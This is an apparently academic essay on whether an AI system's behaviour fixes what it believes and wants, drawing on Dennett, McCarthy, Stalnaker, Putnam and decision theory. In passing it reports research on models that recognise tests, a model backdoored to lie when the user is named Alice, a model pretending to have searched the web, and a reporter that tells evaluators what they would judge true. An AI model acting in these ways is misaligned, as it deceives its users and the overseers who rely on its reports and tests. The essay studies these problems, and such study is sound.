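# Whether behaviour can fix what an AI system believes and wants when different environments would produce the same behaviour

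## What it means for behaviour to leave a goal or belief open

People explain each other's behaviour by citing beliefs and goals. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Users and researchers now explain artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same terms. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who says that a chatbot "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and who therefore knows what to add to the next request. In this usage, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and a goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. The content of a belief or goal is what it is about, which English usually expresses in a "that" clause, as in "the belief that the room is cold" or "the goal that the coin be collected".

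Behaviour is the most common evidence for what an agent believes or wants, but it often fits more than one interpretation. A dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the keys may expect a walk, a car ride, or only that the door will open. Philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, makes one interpretation right and the others wrong.

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the simple case of a household thermostat. Suppose its only rule is to switch on when the sensor reads below 20 and off otherwise. If the sensor gives one unit per degree Celsius and the output fires a boiler, the device keeps a room near 20 degrees. If the sensor is instead a float that gives one unit per centimetre of water, and the output opens an inlet valve, the same device keeps the water in a tank about 20 centimetres deep. With a speedometer and a motor, it controls a train's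 speed.

| Setting | A reading of 18 | What "on" does | Belief one might ascribe | Goal one might ascribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 18 °C | fires the boiler | that the room is too cold | that the room be at 20 °C |
| Tank | 18 cm of water | opens the inlet valve | that the water is too low | that the water be 20 cm deep |
| Train | 18 km/h | powers the motor | that the train is too slow | that the train go at 20 km/h |

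The inside of the device is the same in every row, so Dennett uses letters to describe its "beliefs": it can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The room, tank and train cases each fill in the letters differently.

The thermostat's policy is the rule that determines its output for every possible input, including inputs it has never received, such as a reading of 4,000. Its environment is everything outside it that affects its inputs or is affected by its outputs. The thermostat's single policy works in at least three environments.

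John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended ascribing beliefs even to thermostats, which might seem to have no beliefs whose content could be in question. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He allowed it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

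Talk of beliefs is useful in practice because it briefly states what an engineer knows about a program. The engineer may have the program's full listing but be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the program in its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly to help. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) compares calling a thermostat a believer to counting 1 or 2 as numbers, since both are small cases that a theory should include even though nobody finds them impressive. Readers who dislike the word "belief" can take the weaker view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by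 the philosopher David Chalmers, that a thermostat may lack beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly has representations and goals. The puzzle remains, because a representation of temperature also differs from a representation of depth.

### When a system discriminates two environments

A system discriminates two environments if its outputs would differ between them. For a system without randomness, the test runs the policy separately in each environment, where each output can affect the next input. The system fails to discriminate the two exactly when both runs give the same output at every step. For a system that chooses partly at random, as most chatbots do, the condition is instead that every sequence of outputs has the same probability in both environments.

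By this test, a thermostat can discriminate a room from a tank in a thin sense. If the tank fills in a minute and the room takes an hour to warm, the switch will flip on different schedules. That is no reason to credit the thermostat with a belief about water. A tiny room with a powerful boiler would produce exactly the tank's schedule, so the switching distinguishes these two particular environments but doesn't single out one kind of thing.

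A difference between environments is hidden if it never reaches the system's inputs, so that no policy could respond to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing method at OpenAI that tries to use such a difference. The testers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A person was waiting for the original reply and nobody is waiting for the new one, but the model receives the same conversation. Conventional tests are much easier to recognise. A detector model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations, and its rate for the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. However, the testers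 predicted that one bad habit, using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and after release the rate was 35.2. They attributed most of that error to mismatches between the replay and live set-ups, so a difference that testers suppose is hidden may partly reach the model's inputs.

A system ignores a difference when the difference reaches its inputs but does not change its outputs. Models that answer questions about images provide clear examples. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to pictures of birds and asked five models to count the legs. The models had made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures, but were right only about 1 per cent of the time on the altered ones. Newer models do not reliably do better. *BaseRSI* (2026) reports that on one such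 bird, all 21 runs of the closed-source models it tested answered "two", the right answer for a normal bird, although the third leg was in the image.

A difference that a system seems to ignore may affect its behaviour under other conditions. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, each pairing a normal picture with a copy that had an unusual number of some part, such as ears or wheels. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and most of the errors gave the usual number. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy on the altered pictures to 53.8 per cent. So for at least some pictures, the unusual number affected the answer only when the models had been warned.

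An untested difference is one that would change the outputs, but only in conditions that nobody has yet tried. Smith and colleagues mention a model that earlier researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model will seem truthful to testers who never use that name. Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance that the failure appears at least once is about 10 per cent. Whether a difference is untested therefore depends on which trials have been run, while hidden and ignored differences depend only on the policy and the two environments.

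### Not being able to tell, and there being nothing to tell

Suppose two people can see only a thermostat's switch. One thinks the thermostat controls a room, and the other thinks it controls a tank. There is a fact about which it controls, and they can find out by following the wires, but until they do, their evidence leaves the answer underdetermined.

Suppose two people have traced all of a thermostat's wiring and agree that it hangs in a living room and fires a boiler. One says it believes the room is too cold, and the other says it believes the air touching the sensor is too cold. More study of the wiring can't settle their disagreement. Some further fact, about how the thermostat came to be there or what its designer meant it to do, may make one of them right. If no fact does, the content of the belief is indeterminate, and there is nothing for further investigation to find.

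*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, by the philosopher A. W. Moore, defines the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Suppose two accounts contradict each other, both are compatible with all the same possible evidence, and one of them is true. The evidence merely underdetermines the choice between them if some fact makes one true and the other false, and the choice is indeterminate if there is no such fact. The distinction goes back to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that the choice between rival theories in natural science is underdetermined, while the choice between rival accounts of what the words of a language refer to is indeterminate. He thought that once two accounts agree with every physical fact, nothing is left to make one of them correct. Moore notes that one can resist this verdict by proposing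 physical facts that might settle the choice, such as facts about nerve cells or causal links between words and things.

Moore's condition concerns all possible evidence, and a tester always has much less. When two candidate contents differ in an untested way, the underdetermination is therefore of the mildest kind, since another trial could decide between them. No trial can resolve indeterminacy, which also varies in seriousness. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office and realises that the keycard is at home. They doubt that a deeper truth settles whether this person believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. This matters little, because every candidate puts the card at home. Dennett similarly says that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, whereas a strong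 realist would insist that they have particular beliefs which the observer is unable to discover. Dennett adds that when and why there is no such fact is itself an objective matter.

### Outputs and acts

"Identical behaviour" is ambiguous because "behaviour" can mean a system's output alone or can include what that output acts on. Suppose that closing a thermostat's switch heats a room in one setup and fills a tank in another. The thermostat behaves identically in both setups in the first sense, but not in the second.

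Conversely, many different outputs can count as one act. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, made by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who track only the movements miss this real pattern.

An AI agent may output the same command to delete a file in two different environments. On a live computer, the command deletes the file. In the simulated environments that Williams and colleagues use to test coding agents, another model may write a plausible response to the command, and no live file changes.

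An argument that behaviour leaves content open has to use "behaviour" in the bare-output sense, or its premise of identical behaviour will be false. An opponent may prefer to describe behaviour as acts, which provides much more evidence, but the extra information comes from the environment. Some descriptions of acts also presuppose a goal. Saying that the broker ordered shares, for example, already says something about what he meant to do, so it cannot be independent evidence of his goal. The choice is narrower still with chatbots. People often reveal what they really want when their deeds contradict their words, but Smith and colleagues observe that there is no firm distinction between acting and speaking for a model that only converses.

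### Why more complex systems leave fewer readings

Dennett does not conclude from the thermostat that content is always undetermined. He asks what happens as the device improves. It gets a camera that can recognise people huddled and shivering, a microphone so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that a place is probably cold if it is Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

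Each addition to the device rules out some of the things it could be regulating instead of heat. When its only input was a number, that number could stand for any quantity that rose with the switch on and fell with it off. Once the camera matters, a low reading has to go with shivering occupants, which rules out a water tank. The purchases have to lead to deliveries of something that burns. In logic, a model of a set of statements is a way of assigning things to its symbols that makes the statements true. Dennett borrows the term to say that the class of equally satisfactory models shrinks with each complication, until one interpretation is forced "practically (but never in principle)". At that point, he says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because nobody can imagine another niche in which it would work.

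In the improved device, unlike the original thermostat, the internal state and the environment constrain each other. If the internal state is held fixed, only a very particular environment will suit the device. If the state is free to change and the device is moved somewhere else, it will detect the change and adjust.

The qualification "never in principle" matters because someone could always build an environment that returns the same inputs for the same outputs, however many channels there are. Dennett's own example is Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet that differs from Earth only in a respect its inhabitants cannot detect. Work on coding agents gives a more realistic measure of the difficulty. Williams and colleagues had a judge model compare real continuations of an agent's work with continuations in which a language model made up the tool responses. With no aids for the simulation,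 the judge took it for the real thing in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. When the simulation had the original record, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what random guessing would give. The agent's rich connections to the world made the substitution laborious, as Dennett would expect, but still possible. The judge was a separate model, though, so its failure to tell the two apart does not prove that the agent would have acted identically in both.

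Richer sensory input shrinks the class of environments that fit a system's behaviour only if the system's outputs depend on that input. The image models that answered "two" for a three-legged bird receive far more detail than any thermostat, but when they ignore that detail, their answers fit a world of ordinary birds as well as one with a three-legged bird. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activity partly contained the evidence they failed to use, but only evidence that affects the outputs counts in an argument from behaviour.

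McCarthy reached a similar conclusion by comparing the problem to code-breaking. In a cipher that replaces each letter with another, XQZ could stand for "cat", "dog", "sun" or any other word of three different letters, but a whole page will normally make sense under only one key. McCarthy noted that code-breakers never prove their solution unique, yet almost never find two, except for very short messages. He expected the same of beliefs. Dennett took up the analogy and wrote that the longer the text, the smaller the chance of two "systematically unrelated" decipherings.

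A longer record helps rule out interpretations only if it is also more varied. A thermostat that runs for thirty years repeats the same pattern, on below 20 and off otherwise, so the tank interpretation fits the record as well at the end as on the first day. Systematically related interpretations can also all fit a text of any length. If a fixed rule converts every statement about this room into a statement about an exact replica of it, whatever confirms one interpretation confirms the other.

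McCarthy also proposed a rule for cases where several readings fit the behaviour. Write B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Each choice of B is a different way of ascribing beliefs to the machine, and McCarthy listed standards for judging these choices. The beliefs should be largely consistent, should change sensibly with new information, should make the machine's actions look reasonable given its goals, and should be no more numerous than the behaviour requires. His rule was to say that the machine believes p only if B(s, p) holds for every reasonably good B. Even his thermostat can be described in two ways, either with the three simple beliefs or with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. On a cold day, both descriptions support saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold.

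The agreement about the room, however, depends on the world McCarthy specified at the start. He judged each B as a good or bad account of a machine in a given world, and his thermostat's world contained a room and a furnace. If the tank replaced the room, a good B would ascribe beliefs about water to the same device. If no world is specified, no belief about rooms passes the rule, because the readings that mention tanks and trains do equally well.

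McCarthy doubted that radically different ascriptions would ever be equally good for systems of practical interest, since we would then notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances. This argument is strong against wild alternatives but weaker against ascriptions that agree in every ordinary situation, because friends would have no occasion to notice the difference. Later formal work also gives less reason to expect a unique ascription. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which uses only a system's observable behaviour, holds that there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that behaviour narrows an AI system's beliefs and future conduct only to a range.

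McCarthy's appeal to acquaintances also relies on how much we already know about them. Dennett called rival interpretations practically negligible for human beings, whose basic desires for food, comfort and survival an observer can take for granted. Smith and colleagues note that even with animals, we can usually assume the goals of feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and infer beliefs from those. An observer of a language model is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and has to infer both from the same outputs.

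## Defining belief and goal by what a system would do

An observer who has only a system's outputs could treat beliefs and goals as patterns in those outputs rather than as something behind them. Logical behaviourism, which philosophers of science developed in the 1930s, took this approach. It held that a statement about someone's mind is shorthand for statements about what that person's body does or would do. Its supporters started from verificationism, the view that a statement means no more than the observations that would confirm it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the philosopher Carl Hempel took "It is 23.4 degrees" to mean that the mercury in a thermometer reaches a certain mark and that other instruments agree. He likewise took "Paul has a toothache" to mean that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and says "I have a toothache" when someone asks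 what is wrong.

If this theory were right, two attributions that implied the same actual and possible behaviour would mean the same thing, so nobody would need a further fact to choose between them.

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, reached a similar position by examining how people ordinarily talk about minds. Ryle treated belief as a disposition, a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass is brittle because it would break if a stone hit it, even if no stone ever does. Believing that the ice is dangerously thin is a disposition that shows itself in many more ways. The believer tells others that the ice is thin, objects when they deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. Ryle wrote that these things "hang together on a common propositional hook", because the phrase "thin ice" would occur in a description of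 each.

However, the observer chooses the phrase "thin ice". "Ice that won't bear my weight" describes the wary skating and the shudders equally well. Only what the skater says and infers could favour one phrase over the other, and many animals and machines don't use language.

Other philosophers kept dispositions in the definition of belief but changed what else the definition includes. Richard Braithwaite proposed in the early 1930s that to believe something is to have it in mind and be disposed to act as if it were true. Since 2002, Eric Schwitzgebel has included feelings and habits of thought as well as behaviour. In his view, people believe something to the extent that they fit the typical profile of a believer, so someone who fits only half of it is in between believing and not believing, and there is no hidden fact for an observer to discover.

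### Why a belief alone predicts no behaviour

Ryle added a condition for the person who knows that the ice is thin, who will act in the same ways if he "also cares whether it is thin or thick". In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each objected to behaviourism because it needs such conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates their objection with an example about an umbrella.

1. Logical behaviourists define each mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to produce, and they allow no mental words in the definition.
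2. The belief that it will rain disposes people to carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. People who enjoy getting wet will leave it at home.
3. The desire to stay dry disposes people to carry an umbrella only if they believe that it might rain.
4. A definition of the belief therefore has to mention a desire, and a definition of the desire has to mention a belief.
5. So nobody can define either state on its own in purely behavioural terms.

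The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* makes the same point about a patient who arrives at the dentist at two o'clock. Her arrival shows that she believes she has a two o'clock appointment only if she also wants to be on time. The entry suggests that behaviourists could respond by paraphrasing many mental terms at once. They would then define the belief about rain and the desire to stay dry together, by the behaviour that the two jointly produce.

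This reply removes the circularity, but behaviour is then evidence only for combinations of belief and desire, not for either one alone. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sun and want shade. Watching when she opens it would show which. But some rival combinations lead to the same behaviour in much more than one act, and mathematicians have proved that a change in belief can be offset by a change in goal, leaving behaviour the same.

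Later dispositional definitions mention desires explicitly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held in 1990 that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and external circumstances. The paper applies this kind of view to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. A dispositionalist has to assess such an agent's beliefs and desires together, by asking whether all its dispositions, taken as a whole, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

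### Beliefs as ways of dividing possibilities

Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) built a theory of content on this pairing. Jason Stanley quotes its two central definitions in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. A woman desires that p if she is disposed to do things that would help to bring p about, provided that her beliefs are correct. She believes that p if she is disposed to do things that would help to get her what she wants, provided that p is the case and her other beliefs are correct.

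Stalnaker identified the content of a belief with a division among possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The belief that it is raining separates every world with rain from every world without it. The content is the same whether the believer draws the division in words, pictures or something else. People need beliefs to choose between courses of action, and Stalnaker argued that beliefs only have to distinguish the relevant possibilities to serve that purpose.

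This limits the beliefs we can attribute to a creature that cannot tell certain things apart. Suppose a dog would treat its owner and the owner's identical twin in exactly the same way, in every condition that anyone could arrange. The dog would run up to either one and get a pat, so its behaviour would satisfy its desire for a pat equally well in both cases. Its dispositions therefore give no grounds for saying it believes that the owner, rather than the twin, is at the door. At most, the dog believes that the owner or someone just like the owner has arrived.

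One could attribute the more specific belief to the dog if it wanted to be patted by its owner and nobody else, since running up would then satisfy its desire only if the owner were there. But the dog is equally disposed to seek pats from the twin, so its behaviour supports this specific desire no more than it supports the specific belief.

A better reply comes from the other half of Stalnaker's theory, on which a belief indicates a fact, roughly as a tree's rings indicate its age. A creature believes that p if it is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if p, and because of p. If optimal conditions exclude lookalikes, the dog's state indicates its owner after all. But then the choice of optimal conditions, rather than the dog's behaviour, determines whether the dog has a belief specifically about its owner. The dog lacks that belief only if the twin's arrival counts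 as one of the conditions under which the dog's state should be reliable.

The theory also has trouble with people who distinguish between beliefs that it treats as the same. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus, so on Stalnaker's view the belief that Hesperus is visible in the morning has the same content as the belief that Phosphorus is. Yet Stanley observes that someone could apparently believe one and not the other, and might accept a bet on the sentence about Phosphorus but refuse the same bet on the sentence about Hesperus. Mathematical truths also all hold in every possible world, so on this view they have the same content, which everyone already knows by knowing that 0 = 0. Stalnaker answered that the theory of belief independently supports such coarse contents, so the awkward examples need another explanation. Stalnaker (1990) still held this position.

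### Super-spartans

Despite Chisholm and Geach's objection, behaviourists can still say that mental statements have some behavioural consequences, even if nobody can translate them one by one. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, rejected this weaker claim too. Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince, scream or sweat. They mention their pain only in a pleasant voice. To answer the objection that their children would still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born with the adults' values. To rule out spoken reports of pain as well, Putnam imagined an "X-world" whose inhabitants pretend not to know what pain is. An X-worlder may think that the pain is intolerable and that a scream would disgrace the family, yet show no sign of being in pain.

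If this story is consistent, the bare statement that a person is in pain implies nothing about her behaviour, not even what she will normally or probably do. Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms, but after they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. The word "polio" had always referred to the cause of the symptoms. Pain normally causes wincing, and in Putnam's view a cause cannot be constructed out of its effects.

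A behaviourist may object that the story is untestable because nobody could distinguish an X-worlder from someone who has never felt pain. Putnam replied that evidence other than overt behaviour could distinguish them. Suppose scientists discovered brain waves that could be decoded into people's unspoken thoughts, and the X-worlders' waves decoded into complaints about pain. The best explanation would be that they were in pain. Astronomers reason the same way when they conclude from certain lines in the sun's spectrum that it contains cadmium, although nobody has checked on the sun itself that cadmium produces those lines.

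Putnam also considered the objection that this argument changes the meaning of "pain" to include a state of the brain. He replied that scientists would still change their minds about the brain evidence if they found a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating thoughts about how well the first kind had fooled the visitors.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviourism on different grounds. It argues that behaviourists need only some discoverable difference between the dispositions of people who are in pain and those of people who are not; they don't need everyone in pain to moan. One candidate is the disposition to groan after converting to our values, as a super-spartan does in Putnam's story. The unconverted can have this disposition without ever showing it, just as glass can be brittle without being struck. This is a reply to Putnam's objection that it would be absurd for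 the existence of one convert to decide whether the rest of the species can feel pain.

This is a good reply to the charge that super-spartans have no relevant dispositions, but a less successful defence of the original theory, because the condition "if they stopped valuing silence" mentions a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia contrasts the super-spartans with people who are paralysed. A behaviourist can describe a severed spinal cord in physical terms and make an exception for it, but cannot do the same for a resolve to keep quiet.

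Pain has no content that a "that" clause could express. But Putnam made a parallel point about preferences in a footnote. We cannot predict how a creature that prefers A to B would behave unless we also know its other preferences and beliefs.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

AI researchers have revived behavioural definitions in a form they can test experimentally. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to block a pipe is the right size to stop the water, but it is not an agent because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

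The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will start trying to go left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials.

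This experiment separates two goals that fit the mouse's original behaviour equally well, because a mouse that wanted to be in the right-hand square would keep going right. Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, then makes the ice more or less slippery. If the mouse no longer adjusts its choices to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

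By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in the cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy to earn more reward. The trained policy is usually frozen and will not adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

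The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent values but includes its immediate causes, their method will label those causes as the goal. An experimenter who recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in a certain square.

### A behavioural definition of belief

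*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses the same idea of adaptation to define belief. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. The paper applies this definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and then decides whether to attack.

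The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the target attacks only when the signaller retreats, the signaller's scores are as follows.

| Signaller | Score if it defends | Score if it retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
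| Weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types of signaller do better by defending, so the signaller always defends. The target therefore learns nothing about the signaller's type from seeing it defend, and the probability that the signaller is strong remains 0.9. The target expects to score 0.9 if it holds back and 0.1 if it attacks, so it holds back.

In the one game in ten in which the signaller is weak, the target holds back, just as it would if it had observed a strong signaller. It would have attacked if it had observed a weak one, so by the definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the signaller deceives the target, because the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back and does not believe itself to be strong.

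Under this definition, the target no longer has a belief about the signaller's strength if it would act the same way whether the signaller was strong or weak. Suppose attacking always leaves the target worse off than holding back, even when the signaller is weak. The target will then hold back whatever it observes. It knows as much as before, and the probability is still 0.9, but its belief has disappeared because its pay-offs have changed. A weak signaller that defended could no longer deceive it, since deception requires a false belief.

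The signaller directly observes whether it is strong or weak, but it defends in both cases. So by this definition it has no belief about its own strength.

Changing the size of the pay-offs can also reverse the belief that the definition assigns. Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target scores 10 instead of 1 for attacking a weak signaller. The target now expects to score 0.1 × 10 = 1 by attacking and 0.9 by holding back, so it attacks. It would also attack if it had observed that the signaller was weak, but not if it had observed that the signaller was strong. By the definition, it therefore believes that the signaller is weak, although the probability that the signaller is strong is 0.9. Similarly, someone who carries an umbrella on a 10 per cent chance of rain would count as believing that it will rain.

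A natural remedy is to test the target in more than one decision. If the target also had to bet on the signaller's strength, its bets could reveal a belief that its choice about attacking does not. This brings the definition closer to Stalnaker's, in which a belief guides action in combination with any desires the agent might have.

### What these definitions assume

All of these definitions need the system to be approximately rational, so that its beliefs and goals combine to produce suitable actions. Otherwise an observer could not infer those beliefs and goals from the actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models meet this condition. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment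 gave the higher result. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases for each question and asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

The predictions ordered the most capable models' answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Because a single number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the rules connecting it to the answers are flexible enough, Smolin and Wilder restricted those rules. For example, they required that a model become more likely to choose an action as its belief in the relevant fact rises. The test supports the view that these models are approximately rational on these tasks, but it does not show which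 of several closely related contents a belief has. A number that represents the model's belief that a patient has kidney disease could equally represent its belief that a doctor would diagnose it, if the two go together in every case.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports less favourable evidence. Researchers read a language model's beliefs about its opponent from the model's internal activity and found that it often failed to play the best response to those beliefs. Its choice depended partly on whether the best move was labelled "A" or "B", and stating the belief in the prompt only partly corrected this. An observer who ignored this bias could attribute a move to a belief about the opponent when it came from a preference for a letter.

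Assuming that a system is rational can mislead an observer when the system ignores a difference. The observer will conclude that the system either doesn't believe the difference exists or has no reason to care about it. But a less rational system may register the difference and fail to use it, as the image models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested appear to have done.

The definitions also assume that there is a fact about what the system would do in untested conditions. In the war game, the target cannot see the signaller's strength, yet its belief depends on what it would do if it could. Normal play doesn't show how the target would respond to a retreat either, because the signaller never retreats. If the target has a settled response, another experiment would reveal it. If it has none, the content of its belief is indeterminate too. This could happen with a frozen policy that adapts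 only through retraining, if two retraining runs in the same new environment produced different policies.

Untested differences in behaviour also limit what developers can achieve by training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind but have no measurements of sunshine. The developers want it to report its own best guess about the sunshine, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. The two policies earn the same reward as long as the evaluators judge correctly, but they give different answers when the evaluators are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback during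 training is perfect. Their theorem doesn't refute behavioural definitions of belief, because the two reporters would still behave differently in some possible situation.

Finally, behavioural definitions assume that two systems cannot differ in content unless they also differ in some possible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates this assumption from the weaker demand that claims about minds have behavioural evidence. Someone can accept that demand and still think that minds differ in ways no behaviour reveals. The assumption is false if two identical thermostats, which would behave the same way in any situation, have beliefs about different things because one is in a room and the other in a tank. Stalnaker's appeal to indication already allows for such a difference, since it makes content depend partly on what causes a belief.

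Kenton and colleagues' mouse experiment relies on the same assumption without stating it. Moving the cheese shows that the mouse doesn't simply want to be on the right. But if a substitute looks, smells, tastes and nourishes exactly like cheese, the mouse will follow it just as readily. No change to the ice or the odds will show whether the mouse wants cheese or anything indistinguishable from it. An experimenter who labels the variable "cheese" has assumed an answer before the experiment begins.

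## Why choices do not fix a unique goal

Economists represent beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, which are numbers that measure how much an agent values each outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If an agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, an observer can try to infer its probabilities and utilities from its choices.

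Suppose a woman thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 4 in dry weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather. Her expected utility is 5 if she takes it (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) and 4 if she leaves it (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8), so she takes it. Her neighbour thinks the probability of rain is only 0.25, but he cares more than she does about what happens in rain and less about what happens in dry weather.

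| | Woman | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, rain | 6 | 12 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, dry | 4 | 8/3 |
| Utility of leaving it, rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it, dry | 8 | 16/3 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4 |

The neighbour takes his umbrella too. His utilities are 2 times hers in rain and 2/3 of hers in dry weather, but he thinks rain is 1/2 as likely as she does and dry weather 3/2 as likely, so the differences cancel when expected utilities are calculated. If all his other utilities follow the same rule, they will also make the same choices about taxis, raincoats and bets on the weather.

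Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general formula. If we replace the probability μ(s) of each state of the world s with any other non-zero probability μ̃(s), and multiply every utility in that state by μ(s)/μ̃(s), every act keeps the same expected utility. So even a complete record of the woman's choices among acts would fit any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1.

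The neighbours would also keep making the same choices after hearing a weather forecast if they agree about how reliable it is, because the forecast would shift their odds of rain by the same factor.

### The assumption behind Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The umbrella example is consistent with this theorem because Savage assumed that a consequence has the same utility in every state of the world, so £10 must be worth as much in rain as in dry weather. If the woman meets this assumption, her neighbour does not, because £10 is worth three times as much to the neighbour in rain.

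Without this assumption, the probabilities are no longer unique. Jacques Drèze pointed this out in 1961, and Robert Aumann later did so in a letter to Savage, as *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) recounts. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

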